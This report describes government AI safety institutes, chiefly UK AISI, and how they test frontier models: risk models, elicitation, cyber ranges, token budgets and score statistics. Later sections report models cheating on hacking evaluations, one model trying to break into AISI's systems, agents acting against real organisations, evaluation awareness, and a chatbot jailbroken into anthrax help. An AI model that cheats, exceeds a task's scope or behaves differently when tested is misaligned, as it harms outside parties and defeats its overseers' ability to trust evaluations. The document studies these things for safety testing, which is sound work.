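# Government AI safety institutes: how bodies that train no frontier models shaped AI testing

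## What the institutes are and what counts as setting a norm

Government AI safety institutes are public bodies that test the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models and study how to test them. The best known is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is a smaller body in the Commerce Department and took a longer name in autumn 2026. Neither institute trains the models it tests, which come from companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. An institute normally needs the company's agreement to test a model before its release.

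A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. It can write software, answer questions about chemistry and hold a conversation, so its developer cannot list in advance everything it might do. This is why models need evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are the measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. AISI has, for example, had models attempt a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours. It has also tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused at first but complied after a custom algorithm sent it thousands of prompts, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

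### Origins

AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak later told The New York Times that the pace of development had surprised even the company heads. The government first set up a Frontier AI Taskforce, then Sunak announced its successor, AISI, at an international summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. At the same summit, eleven countries and the leading developers agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations, so the developers' cooperation was part of the arrangement from the start.

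The case for doing this work inside government appears in DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Most evaluations of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that made them, and nobody outside could verify the results. DSIT also argued that only governments can run evaluations on matters of national security, since these require very sensitive knowledge. It set out four areas for early testing:

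- capabilities that could help someone do harm, such as skill in hacking or biology;
- effects on society, including bias and manipulation;
- the strength of safeguards and other security measures;
- loss of control, meaning abilities such as deceiving human operators or copying itself without permission.

DSIT also stated explicitly that the institute is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe, and takes no responsibility for a developer's decision to release a model. The government showed no wish to change this in October 2025, when a member of the House of Lords asked about giving AISI binding regulatory functions. The minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

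The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in the week of the Bletchley summit, and the Commerce Department built it up during 2024 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards laboratory. According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the body now works through voluntary standards and voluntary agreements with developers. It leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and examines foreign models for backdoors. Unlike the UK's AISI, it also represents US interests abroad against regulation that the current administration considers burdensome.

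In May 2024, the AI Security Institute said in its *Fourth progress report* (2024) that it wanted a network of institutes that would divide up research and testing and make it easier for developers to deal with many governments at once. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November, with nine countries and the European Union as founding members. It is a forum for its members' institutes, whose joint documents later contributed to written guidance.

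The names have changed often enough to confuse anyone reading documents from different years:

- November 2023: the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, and the US announced a body of the same name.
- 14 February 2025: the British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security".
- 3 June 2025: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become CAISI and stay within NIST, as described in ARI's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025).
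- Late 2025: the Network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.
- Autumn 2026: CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

The last of these followed President Donald Trump's September 2026 order telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The new name was in use by 12 October, when it appeared in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

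The effect of the British institute's change of name on its work is less clear. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* presented the change as a move away from bias and free speech towards cybersecurity and crime, while the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the work "won't change". The evidence partly supports both accounts. DSIT's list in 2023 included bias, which is absent from the examples of current research on the AI Security Institute's website. Those examples still include AI's influence on people's views and the risk of losing control of AI systems, neither of which is a conventional security topic.

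### Money and people

The two main bodies differ greatly in size. The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year and priority access to computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. In October 2026, HM Treasury, the finance ministry, promised an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

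AISI's staff has grown quickly. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chairs it, found only one AI researcher in the department when he arrived in June 2023. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers. It now says it has over 100 technical staff, but the New York Times reported roughly 100 employees in total in May 2026, so the exact number is uncertain.

CAISI has had about an eighth of that money. Congress allocated it $10 million for the 2026 budget year, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of the House of Representatives asked for more. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* starts from a base of $11 million and requests another $16 million, for a total of $27 million. In June, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) put the planned total at $28 million. Both totals are requests, and Congress was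 still working on the 2027 budget then. Even $28 million would be only about a third of AISI's yearly funding.

CAISI has no comparable public head count. NIST lists 93 positions in 2026 for all its AI work, including CAISI, and the request would add 34, among them five AI evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in offensive hacking. NIST expected to publish eight rapid testing reports on frontier models in 2027 with the increase and four without it. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026) reported that by November 2026 the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its officials had also begun to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

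### Why it matters that they build nothing

Some developers justify their existence by arguing that a body must build frontier models to influence how safely others build them. OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, said the company had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to address the impact of artificial general intelligence effectively, and that "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient." It defined artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

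The Charter does not explain why, but three reasons are plausible. Whoever trains a model sees it first and can study it most closely. People who know how to draw out a model's full ability tend to work for the developers. And a company is more likely to copy a rival that has adopted a burdensome precaution and stayed competitive than to take advice from an outsider with nothing at stake. If these reasons are right, a government office that trains no models should have had little effect on how the industry tests.

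The institutes are therefore a useful but limited test case. Their influence could show that an organisation can shape safety practice without building frontier models. But because they borrow models from developers and hire people who learned the work there, it would remain unclear whether safety practice would look the same if no developer had cared about it. OpenAI's claim also concerned AI's whole effect on society, of which testing is a small part. Someone could accept that the institutes shaped testing and still believe that only those who train models can make the decisions that matter most (what to train, and when to stop).

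### Copied practices, expectations and duties

An evaluation norm is a way of testing, or a duty to test, that developers and evaluators follow or that others expect them to follow. These norms vary in strength.

The weakest kind of norm is a practice that others copy without being asked to. Australia opened its own AI security centre in 2026, the year after AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, went there to meet government leaders. Olivia Shen, a policy researcher who helped organise the visit, told The New York Times that the British institute had become a template. The next kind is a stated expectation, where a public body writes down what good testing looks like but sets no penalty for ignoring it. For example, NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a CAISI draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability that a person gains from using AI. The strongest kind is a legal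 duty, such as the one in the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and try to break their safeguards.

Each of these calls for different evidence. Showing that a practice was copied from an institute means ruling out that the copier arrived at it alone or learned it from a developer. In the Australian case, the order of events and an informed witness suggest copying but don't prove it. For a stated expectation, the evidence needed is that developers changed what they do after the document appeared. A legal duty always comes from a legislature, so an institute can contribute only indirectly, through methods or wording that lawmakers adopted. A vaguely worded statute may also have less effect than an informal practice that every developer follows exactly.

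### Where the authority might come from

If the institutes shaped testing without building models or holding regulatory powers, something else must have made developers listen to them. There are three main candidates, and each leads to a prediction about what would happen if it alone disappeared.

One feature of the institutes is state backing. The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its design as "the authority of government" combined with the expertise and agility of the private sector. That authority brings public money, classified knowledge about weapons, and access to ministers who could one day legislate. If state backing is what matters, then turning AISI into a private charity with the same staff and access to models should make its tests of weapons-related abilities worse. Other governments should also stop treating its findings as official, and developers should feel freer to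 ignore its advice. If little changed, the state was mainly a source of funds.

Another possible source of the institutes' influence is staff who came from the developers. Leung used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, and AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. On this account, if capable officials who had never worked on a frontier model replaced them, with the same budget and access, the institutes would still receive models to test. But the testers would find fewer flaws that the developer had missed, and outsiders would have less reason to adopt their methods. The institutes' influence should then fade over a year or two as the quality of their work declined.

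The remaining possible explanation for the institutes' influence is the developers' consent. If companies withdrew it, an institute could still test models on public sale and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. AISI published tests of publicly available models in 2024. But the institute would lose the chance to report a flaw before release, when a developer can fix it most easily. If it could test only open-weight models, it would also fall behind the frontier. AISI found that on cyber tasks, recent open-weight models match closed models released four to seven months earlier. Consent explains most of an institute's influence if developers stop acting on its findings once access ends, and less if they keep using its methods. This became a practical question in September 2026, when the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, according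 to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. In April, AISI had been the only non-American government body with access to Anthropic's Mythos model.

These predictions may not show which factor was responsible for the institutes' influence. They would if each factor added its own amount, because removing one would then reveal its share. But if the factors work more like numbers multiplied together, removing any one brings influence close to zero, and all three tests come out positive. Asking which factor was responsible then makes no more sense than asking whether a field's length or its width is responsible for its area. An institute with no access has nothing to test before release, one without skilled staff cannot use its access, and one without state backing may never get either.

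The effect of state support is hard to isolate because the other factors are tied to it. Engineers may accept lower pay because the work is for a government, and a developer may hand over a model partly because it would prefer friendly testing to legislation. An institute that loses state support could therefore lose staff and access at the same time. The effect of a change can also be delayed, since published methods and free software remain in use after the institute that made them has weakened. Steady influence in the months after a change is therefore poor evidence that the change did not matter. The importance of state support may also vary with the strength of the norm, because other testers can copy a good method from an institute that has lost its government's support, but only a state can create a legal duty.

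## How an institute tests a model it did not build

An institute that tests an unreleased model has to meet the developer's launch date, so it must do most of its preparation before the model arrives. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) describes AISI's approach after its first year of work. AISI chose models that it expected to match or beat the best then available, using training compute as a rough guide. It acknowledged that this rule could miss other risky systems.

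### From a risk to a report

Suppose AISI wants to know whether a new model would help an inexperienced person break into a company's network. Staff begin with a risk model, a description of the steps that lead from something the model can do to actual harm. In this case it would cover who the attacker is, what they can't do alone, and what kind of help would let them do it. AISI argued that without a risk model, nobody can translate a test score into an assessment of risk.

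AISI also wanted to use its risk models to derive capability thresholds, which are abilities that point to a severe risk and should lead someone to act. It hoped to decide in advance which test results would count as crossing each threshold, but in 2024 this was still a plan.

Developers have written their own thresholds, such as the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's *path to astra*. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Hardened systems are those whose owners have deliberately closed off common weaknesses. To test for the second ability, a tester needs a well-defended network and must give the model no hints.

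Next, staff need tasks that cover the whole risk model, because AISI found that a model's results varied greatly between areas of hacking, so a poor result in one area did little to predict results in the others. If the attacker in the risk model is a beginner, the prompts should read like a beginner's. AISI suggested taking them from recorded conversations between such users and AI systems. Some abilities are too dangerous to test directly, so staff use a safer stand-in and work with experts to check that it is a fair substitute. AISI also prefers tasks that give partial credit, because knowing that a model completed 20 of 32 steps, rather than only that it failed, gives staff some warning of what its successor might do.

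A score then needs a baseline for comparison. A 40% success rate would be alarming if experts managed 30%, but unremarkable if last year's models already reached 45%. AISI compares models with people or with other leading models. Human scores can change with how long people have, whether they may use the internet, and what incentive they have to try hard. For model baselines, AISI regularly runs its tests on publicly available systems. It has to decide how much effort to spend on each older model, because a new model that gets more effort than its predecessors will look like a bigger advance than it is.

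Before it receives a model, AISI writes down its methods, scoring rules and the kinds of claim it expects to make, and drafts and reviews the report. This is preregistration, a practice common in medicine and psychology, where it stops researchers from choosing their analysis after seeing the results. AISI adapted it partly to save time, since reviewers can check the design before there is a deadline. Staff leave the final prompts and settings open because they can tune them only once they have the model.

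The developer then gives the institute access to the model, and the kind of access affects what a test can find. AISI asks for the version that the public will use and for a "helpful-only" version, which follows instructions without the usual training to refuse harmful ones. It also wants to switch safeguards on and off, train the model further, and see the developer's own test results. AISI has to protect its tests, because a company that could read the questions could prepare its next model for them. The developer may, for instance, promise not to log AISI's prompts. Inside the institute, each company and exercise has a code name, and only staff who need the information can see it.

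Once staff have access, they turn to elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. They reword prompts, adjust settings such as how much the model's answers vary, train it on similar questions, and look for ways around its safeguards. They also build scaffolding, which is software that lets the model use tools, read files and try again after an error. Too little elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless. But if staff tune their prompts on the same tasks they later score, they overstate the model's ability, so AISI keeps separate sets of tasks for tuning and testing, which it calls standard practice in machine learning. In 2024, AISI said it was still a long way from being able to claim that it could get as much out of a model as a motivated attacker could.

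Scoring is simple when a computer can check the result. For open-ended answers, experts write a grading guide, a language model applies it, and AISI compares the grades with those of human experts. Staff also need to read the transcripts, the records of what the model did. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a case study in which staff checked 6,390 transcripts for refusals and faulty use of tools, both of which can produce a failing score that has little to do with ability. Transcripts can also reveal cheating. In July 2026, AISI reported finding it in all its cyber capability evaluations.

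AISI aims to report to the developer before release, without revealing its full methods. It does not certify models as safe, because it considers the science of testing too young.

### Four techniques and three tiers

AISI relied on four techniques in 2024, which differ in the resources they need and how closely they resemble real use. The one that needs the fewest resources is a set of automated questions that test whether a model can give instructions, solve problems or coach someone in a given field. A computer grades the answers, so staff can cover many fields quickly. However, the questions don't reflect how people seek help with a real project, and AISI warned against drawing strong conclusions from these tests alone. Question sets were already a standard way to compare language models, and AISI adapted them to dangerous subjects.

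In an agent task, the model gets a goal and tools, then works through many steps with little or no help. AISI often uses capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model has to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. The format comes from hacking competitions and suits automated testing because the model either finds the text or does not.

In expert red teaming, specialists spend time trying to get harmful help from a model. They may follow a set scenario, such as the steps of a particular crime, or start from a broad goal like "make a lot of money" and see how far the model gets. This gives detailed insight into a model, but AISI usually tests each scenario only once, so it cannot tell how often a result would recur. Red teaming is much older than AI, and developers were using it before AISI existed, so AISI's main addition was the government's knowledge of national security.

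Human uplift studies come closest to answering the question in the risk model, because they compare people who have AI with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, which AISI commissioned from the research organisation RAND, studied less skilled attackers. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted cybersecurity challenges in a randomised controlled trial. The trial assigned them to groups by chance, so a difference in results is unlikely to reflect who chose to use the AI. AISI took this method from medicine and the social sciences.

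The trial ran for around five months, which is too long for a model's release to wait. But if a trial shows how capable a model must be to make a real difference to beginners, staff can use cheaper, automated tests to check whether later models have reached that level.

AISI's answer to the shortage of time was to begin with cheap tests and continue only if these gave it a reason to. Its 2024 pilot had three tiers:

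- **Tier 1, light:** automated tests across many areas. The tests take a few days, and the whole process, including checks and a report, takes one to two weeks.
- **Tier 2, standard:** if Tier 1 suggests that a model is more capable than earlier ones in an area of concern, staff do elicitation by hand, develop new attacks on its safeguards and carry out some red teaming. This takes one to two weeks.
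- **Tier 3, elevated:** for a large jump in ability or worrying results in Tier 2, experts do full red teaming, and AISI may run an uplift study. This takes several weeks.

The tiers work much like medical screening, in which everyone gets a quick test and those who need it get a thorough one. In both, a false negative on the first test ends the investigation. AISI described the tiers as an ideal it was working towards, and said it was an open question how well results in one predicted results in the next. Testing a model that needed all three would take well over a month. To gain time, AISI considered doing most of the work on an earlier "proxy" version of the model, but it had not settled how closely the proxy would have to resemble the final version.

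### The joint tests of 2024 and what followed

The UK and US institutes agreed in April 2024 to test advanced models together, share access to them and exchange staff. According to AISI, they published two joint pre-deployment evaluations that year, one of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November and one of OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. AISI had begun testing models before release by February 2024, and the joint evaluations added a second government working on the same model. Both reports appeared within two months of AISI's description of its tiers, when the procedure was still a pilot.

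Institutes in other countries soon joined in. In an exercise with results published in July 2025, Singapore's institute led tests of whether AI agents leak sensitive information or assist fraud, and the UK's AI Security Institute led the cybersecurity tests. The UK institute said the participants cared less about how the models scored than about how to run such tests. Earlier exercises had shown that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes." If that is right, two institutes can run what they believe is the same test and reach different conclusions about a model.

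Much of AISI's later work on method deals with this problem. In 2025, AISI published a protocol for elicitation experiments, a statistical framework for judging automated graders, and HiBayES, a statistical tool for grouped results. In 2026 it added optstop, which keeps running tests where the result is uncertain and stops where it is precise enough. Another new tool, Transect, helps staff follow what an agent did in a long transcript. The 2024 procedure is still recognisable, but written rules have replaced some of its judgement calls.

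AISI's four techniques of 2024 mainly measured what a model could do when asked. By 2026 AISI was also testing what models tend to do, for example whether they would sabotage AI safety research, although a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. An AISI team now also attacks the systems that developers use to monitor AI agents inside their own companies, so part of the testing concerns the developer rather than the model.

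### Cyber ranges and Zero Energy

The tasks changed most in cybersecurity. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes how AISI moved from public capture-the-flag tasks to cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where people or programs can attempt attacks without harming anyone. The public tasks were too simple and unrealistic, and they rarely included the monitoring that a real attacker has to avoid. A range can combine several operating systems, a realistic layout and working defences.

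The security industry already used ranges for training before AISI built its own. In a statement on SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, AISI credits SpecterOps, a US security company, for "expertise in designing and building" the ranges behind its research on multi-step attacks. The company now offers dozens of ready-made scenarios to organisations that want to evaluate AI. AISI's own contribution seems to have been deciding what the ranges should measure and making them a regular test for new frontier models.

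AISI's best-known early range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. AISI followed it with several harder ranges, on which it consulted Britain's cybersecurity agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers the hardest range so far.

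Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research sections, and its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated computer for administrators. AISI built it with SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its security design (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weakness planted by AISI for the model to find, so nobody knew in advance whether there was a way in. The model received only the goal of gaining administrative control of the research section.

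AISI spent five months on the range, and two OpenAI models solved it the first time they tried. The counts below come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
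| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took only four days, from 10 to 13 November. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer. AISI also reported that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in its earlier ranges.

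These results need several qualifications, most of which AISI listed itself. The models' cyber safeguards were off, so the public could not expect the same help. The range had automated protection but no security staff to respond to an alarm, and AISI turned off one of Windows' defences because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the network's configuration also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. These conditions made the task easier, but AISI noted that better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the results. The test therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on what these models could do to a real company.

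The network was also unusual because it was small, had no real users and ran entirely on the company's own premises, while most organisations depend on cloud services. The models' success shows that good defences may not be enough to protect a network of this kind, but it is much weaker evidence about other kinds.

AISI tests models for cyber ability under deliberately permissive conditions, with some safety filters disabled and the open internet available. In the summer of 2026, these conditions led to an incident in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations (AISI's *Incident Report*).

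### How the computing budget changes the score

Zorz reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Testers commonly limit how many tokens an agent may use on a task. Until early 2026, AISI based its estimates of progress in hacking on a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. That limit would have ended a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run after about 3% of the tokens it needed, and the tester would have recorded a failure.

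By March 2026, AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, had found that evaluators need large token budgets to understand the hacking ability of recent models (AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*). AISI then investigated whether the same was true in other fields.

The larger study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five public benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. It also used existing AISI results from two cyber tests, which brought the number of models to 12. Inference compute, or test-time compute, is the computing a model uses while working on a task rather than during training.

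The researchers gave each model between 5 million and 30 million tokens per attempt on the public benchmarks, 10 to 1,000 times more than usual. When a model's working memory filled up, it summarised its earlier work and continued. It could also submit up to 999 answers. In half of the attempts it received feedback on whether each answer was right, and in the other half it received only an acknowledgement. Each model made five attempts at every task under each condition. The researchers deliberately kept these methods simple, so tailoring the set-up to each benchmark might produce higher scores.

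The effect on scores was large, but it varied by field. AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives the main figures:

- An increase from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25% on software engineering tasks.
- On mathematics and academic questions the gain was about 22%, although the limit for some of these was 5 million.
- In AISI's own set of short hacking tasks, models solved around 8% of the tasks only after 10 million tokens or more.
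- No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.
- On a benchmark of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual budget.

According to AISI, the fields differ because extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work. When a program crashes or an attack fails, the agent gets a signal to try something else, but a model that gives medical advice gets no such signal.

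Small token budgets also make agents look less capable on long tasks, which are often the ones that matter most for judging risk. Using 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, an independent evaluation group, AISI found that the number of tokens agents needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first.

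The number of tokens a model may use in a test affects its "time horizon", a common measure of progress. AISI defines this as the length of task, measured in human working time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. On AISI's hacking tasks, the best models had a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens, and the same models had a horizon of about 14 hours with 50 million. A government that saw only the lower figure would have underestimated the models' horizon by a factor of about seven.

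The token limit also affected how fast AI seemed to be improving. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon for hacking tasks doubled every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, as quoted in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The February estimate used the limit of 2.5 million tokens. When AISI raised the limit to 50 million, the trend for models from the past year was about 60% steeper, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. If the same correction applied to the whole period, the doubling time would fall from 4.7 months to about 3.

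These numbers warrant caution. Human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty, and AISI has checked how it relates to tokens in only two fields. Newer models also did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. The study's mathematics benchmark had only 12 tasks. Still, the main finding does not depend on the exact figures. If a model is still solving more tasks when the budget runs out, its score is a minimum estimate of its ability.

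For current models, the median cost of $168 for Zero Energy makes it hard to argue that very large budgets exaggerate the danger because few criminals would pay for them. That objection may have been reasonable when long runs were expensive. Scores at low budgets are still useful for judging what someone with little money could do, so a tester should report results at several budgets, not just the highest.

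AISI now tests frontier models at several budgets and is working on a way to identify the smallest budget that gives a reliable answer. McFadyen and colleagues cite earlier evidence from METR, the research group Epoch AI and several developers showing that extra computing improves scores. AISI added to this by applying the same set-up across many fields and making the results part of its regular testing.

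Other researchers now work in a similar way. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of AI agents for attack and defence in cybersecurity, tracked how success rose with the money spent. The researchers ran their tests on Inspect, AISI's free testing software, which recorded the costs. The study appeared a month after AISI's paper, so AISI's software is a more likely influence on it than AISI's findings.

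### When two testers report different scores

A developer and an institute often publish different scores for the same model. Part of the difference may be due to chance, and testers can easily underestimate how much.

Suppose a model solves 24 of 40 tasks, or 60%. If the tasks are a fair sample of a wider field, 60% is an estimate of how often the model would succeed across that field. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 40), or about 0.077. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors in each direction, from about 45% to 75%.

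Now suppose the tester runs each of the 40 tasks ten times and again gets 60%, with 240 successes in 400 runs. If the 400 results were independent, the standard error would be √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400), or about 0.024, and the interval would shrink to 55–65%. But the model might solve 24 of the tasks every time and fail the other 16 every time. The extra runs would then add no information about its performance on the wider field of tasks, and the correct interval would still be 45–75%.

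Most real cases fall in between. Statisticians use a correlation, ρ, between 0 and 1, to describe how strongly runs of the same task agree. With ten runs per task, the 400 runs give as much information as 400 / (1 + 9ρ) independent results. If ρ is 0.5, that is about 73 results, and the interval is about 49–71%.

Repeated runs are still useful because they show how reliably a model solves each task, which matters if an attacker can keep trying. They also measure precisely how the model performs on these 40 tasks, but the narrow interval they produce should not be used for claims about hacking or biology in general. HiBayES, the statistical tool that AISI published in 2025, addresses this by accounting for the grouping of results. The underlying statistics are much older, so this is another method that AISI adapted.

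Zero Energy is an extreme example because it is a single task. If the runs were independent, 12 successes out of 12 mean that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on that range is probably above 74%. But no number of successes there would show how well it would do on a different network.

Suppose an institute reports 60% for a model and its developer reports 70%, each using its own set of 40 tasks. The difference is 10 percentage points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −11 to +31, so the two scores are compatible with the same underlying ability. If each side had run its tasks ten times and treated the 400 results as independent, the interval would be about 3 to 17. An outsider might then wrongly accuse the developer of exaggerating, or the institute of poor elicitation.

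If the institute and the developer used the same 40 tasks, they can compare results task by task. The developer's 28 successes might include all 24 of the institute's and four more, in which case they would disagree on only four tasks. If chance alone decided which side succeeded on each of those, the same side would succeed on all four one time in eight, so this result is weak evidence of a real difference. Repeated runs do help here, because they would show whether the gap on those four tasks persists.

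A gap that persists has a cause other than chance. The two sides may have tested different versions of the model, switched on different safeguards, or used different tools or graders. A difference in token budget alone could produce a gap far larger than 10 points. Comparing scores is therefore of little use unless both sides publish these details.

Irregular and AISI reached different conclusions about whether GPT-6 Astra can successfully attack hardened targets, and chance cannot explain the difference. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded in every simulated network attack, but concludes that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets." In AISI's tests, the model succeeded in all 11 completed runs against Zero Energy, a hardened network, and Constantin reported that AISI saw this as support for OpenAI's "Critical" rating.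 That rating depends partly on what counts as a hardened target, and the two testers may have set different standards. The results could also differ because of detection, since GPT-6 Astra succeeded in only 52% of Irregular's evasion tests and Zero Energy had no security staff to notice an intruder.

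## Where the tests have failed

A test can fail because of the model's behaviour as well as the testers' setup. The model may reach the right answer by a forbidden method, behave well because it has recognised the test, or act on people and computers outside the test. AISI dealt with all three problems in 2026, and the third led it to suspend part of its work.

### Cheating on hacking tasks

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July 2026, defines cheating as taking an action that is outside a task's scope, or that its rules forbid, to reach the goal by a shortcut. The tasks were hacking challenges, so hacking the target did not count. Cheating included searching the internet for a solution, attacking other computers, and probing the testing software for the answer. The definition does not require intent to deceive, and AISI had not prompted the models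 to cheat.

A language model read the full record of each run and flagged any cheating. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples that staff had identified by hand. Because the monitor can still miss cases, AISI treats its figures as minimums. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates, which come from 475 runs of each model:

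| Model | Developer | Runs with a detected attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

If the runs were independent, each rate would have a margin of error of about two to three percentage points. The differences among OpenAI's three models could then be due to chance, while the gap between the top and bottom of the table probably isn't. The margins would be wider if the runs included repeats of the same tasks. AISI saw no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated, and thinks the details of each model's training matter more.

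Cheating can make a model's failure on a capability test look like a success. Suppose a model solves 24 of 40 tasks, four of them by finding the answers online. Its reported score is 60%, but it showed the tested ability on only 50% of the tasks. To prevent this, AISI's staff read transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation it publishes. AISI believes that no model has cheated undetected in its published results, but it can't be certain, because undetected cheating looks like ordinary success. Cheating had already significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

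When AISI asked the models afterwards about suspicious or prohibited actions, they did not consistently mention the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some acknowledged the action but said the rules allowed it, which may have been a genuine misunderstanding. Their written reasoning often contained nothing about the cheating either, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. AISI could not check the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 because it did not have full access to it.

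Other testers had reported cheating by frontier models more than a year earlier. AISI added to this by applying one definition and one monitor to several models and publishing the results by name, including those of companies whose cooperation it needs. This probably helped its standing as an example to other testers, but the study also showed that following the example takes a lot of work, partly because transcripts take time to read. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in the same week that the pace of development and the cost of computing were already straining evaluators.

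In one case in the study, AISI had set up a task incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert. AISI reported no damage, but said the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems. It said it had since strengthened its own. A week after AISI published this account, its security team detected a more serious incident.

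### Test awareness

Test awareness, or evaluation awareness, is a model's ability to recognise when someone is testing it. A model may state this recognition in its output or written reasoning, or researchers may be able to detect it only by examining the model's internal workings (cheema, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 2026). Alignment evaluations test whether a model acts as its developers and users intend, including whether it respects the limits they set. In AISI's tests, a pre-release model considered that it might be in such an evaluation in 96% of cases (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

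A good result on such a test is reassuring only if the model would behave the same way in ordinary use. Suppose a model attacks an uninvolved person's computer in 40% of runs when it does not suspect a test, but in only 2% when it does. If it suspects a test 96% of the time during testing, testers will see attacks in about 3.5% of runs. If it is suspicious only 10% of the time in ordinary use, the rate there will be about 36%. More test runs would not reveal the problem, because they would only measure the 3.5% more precisely.

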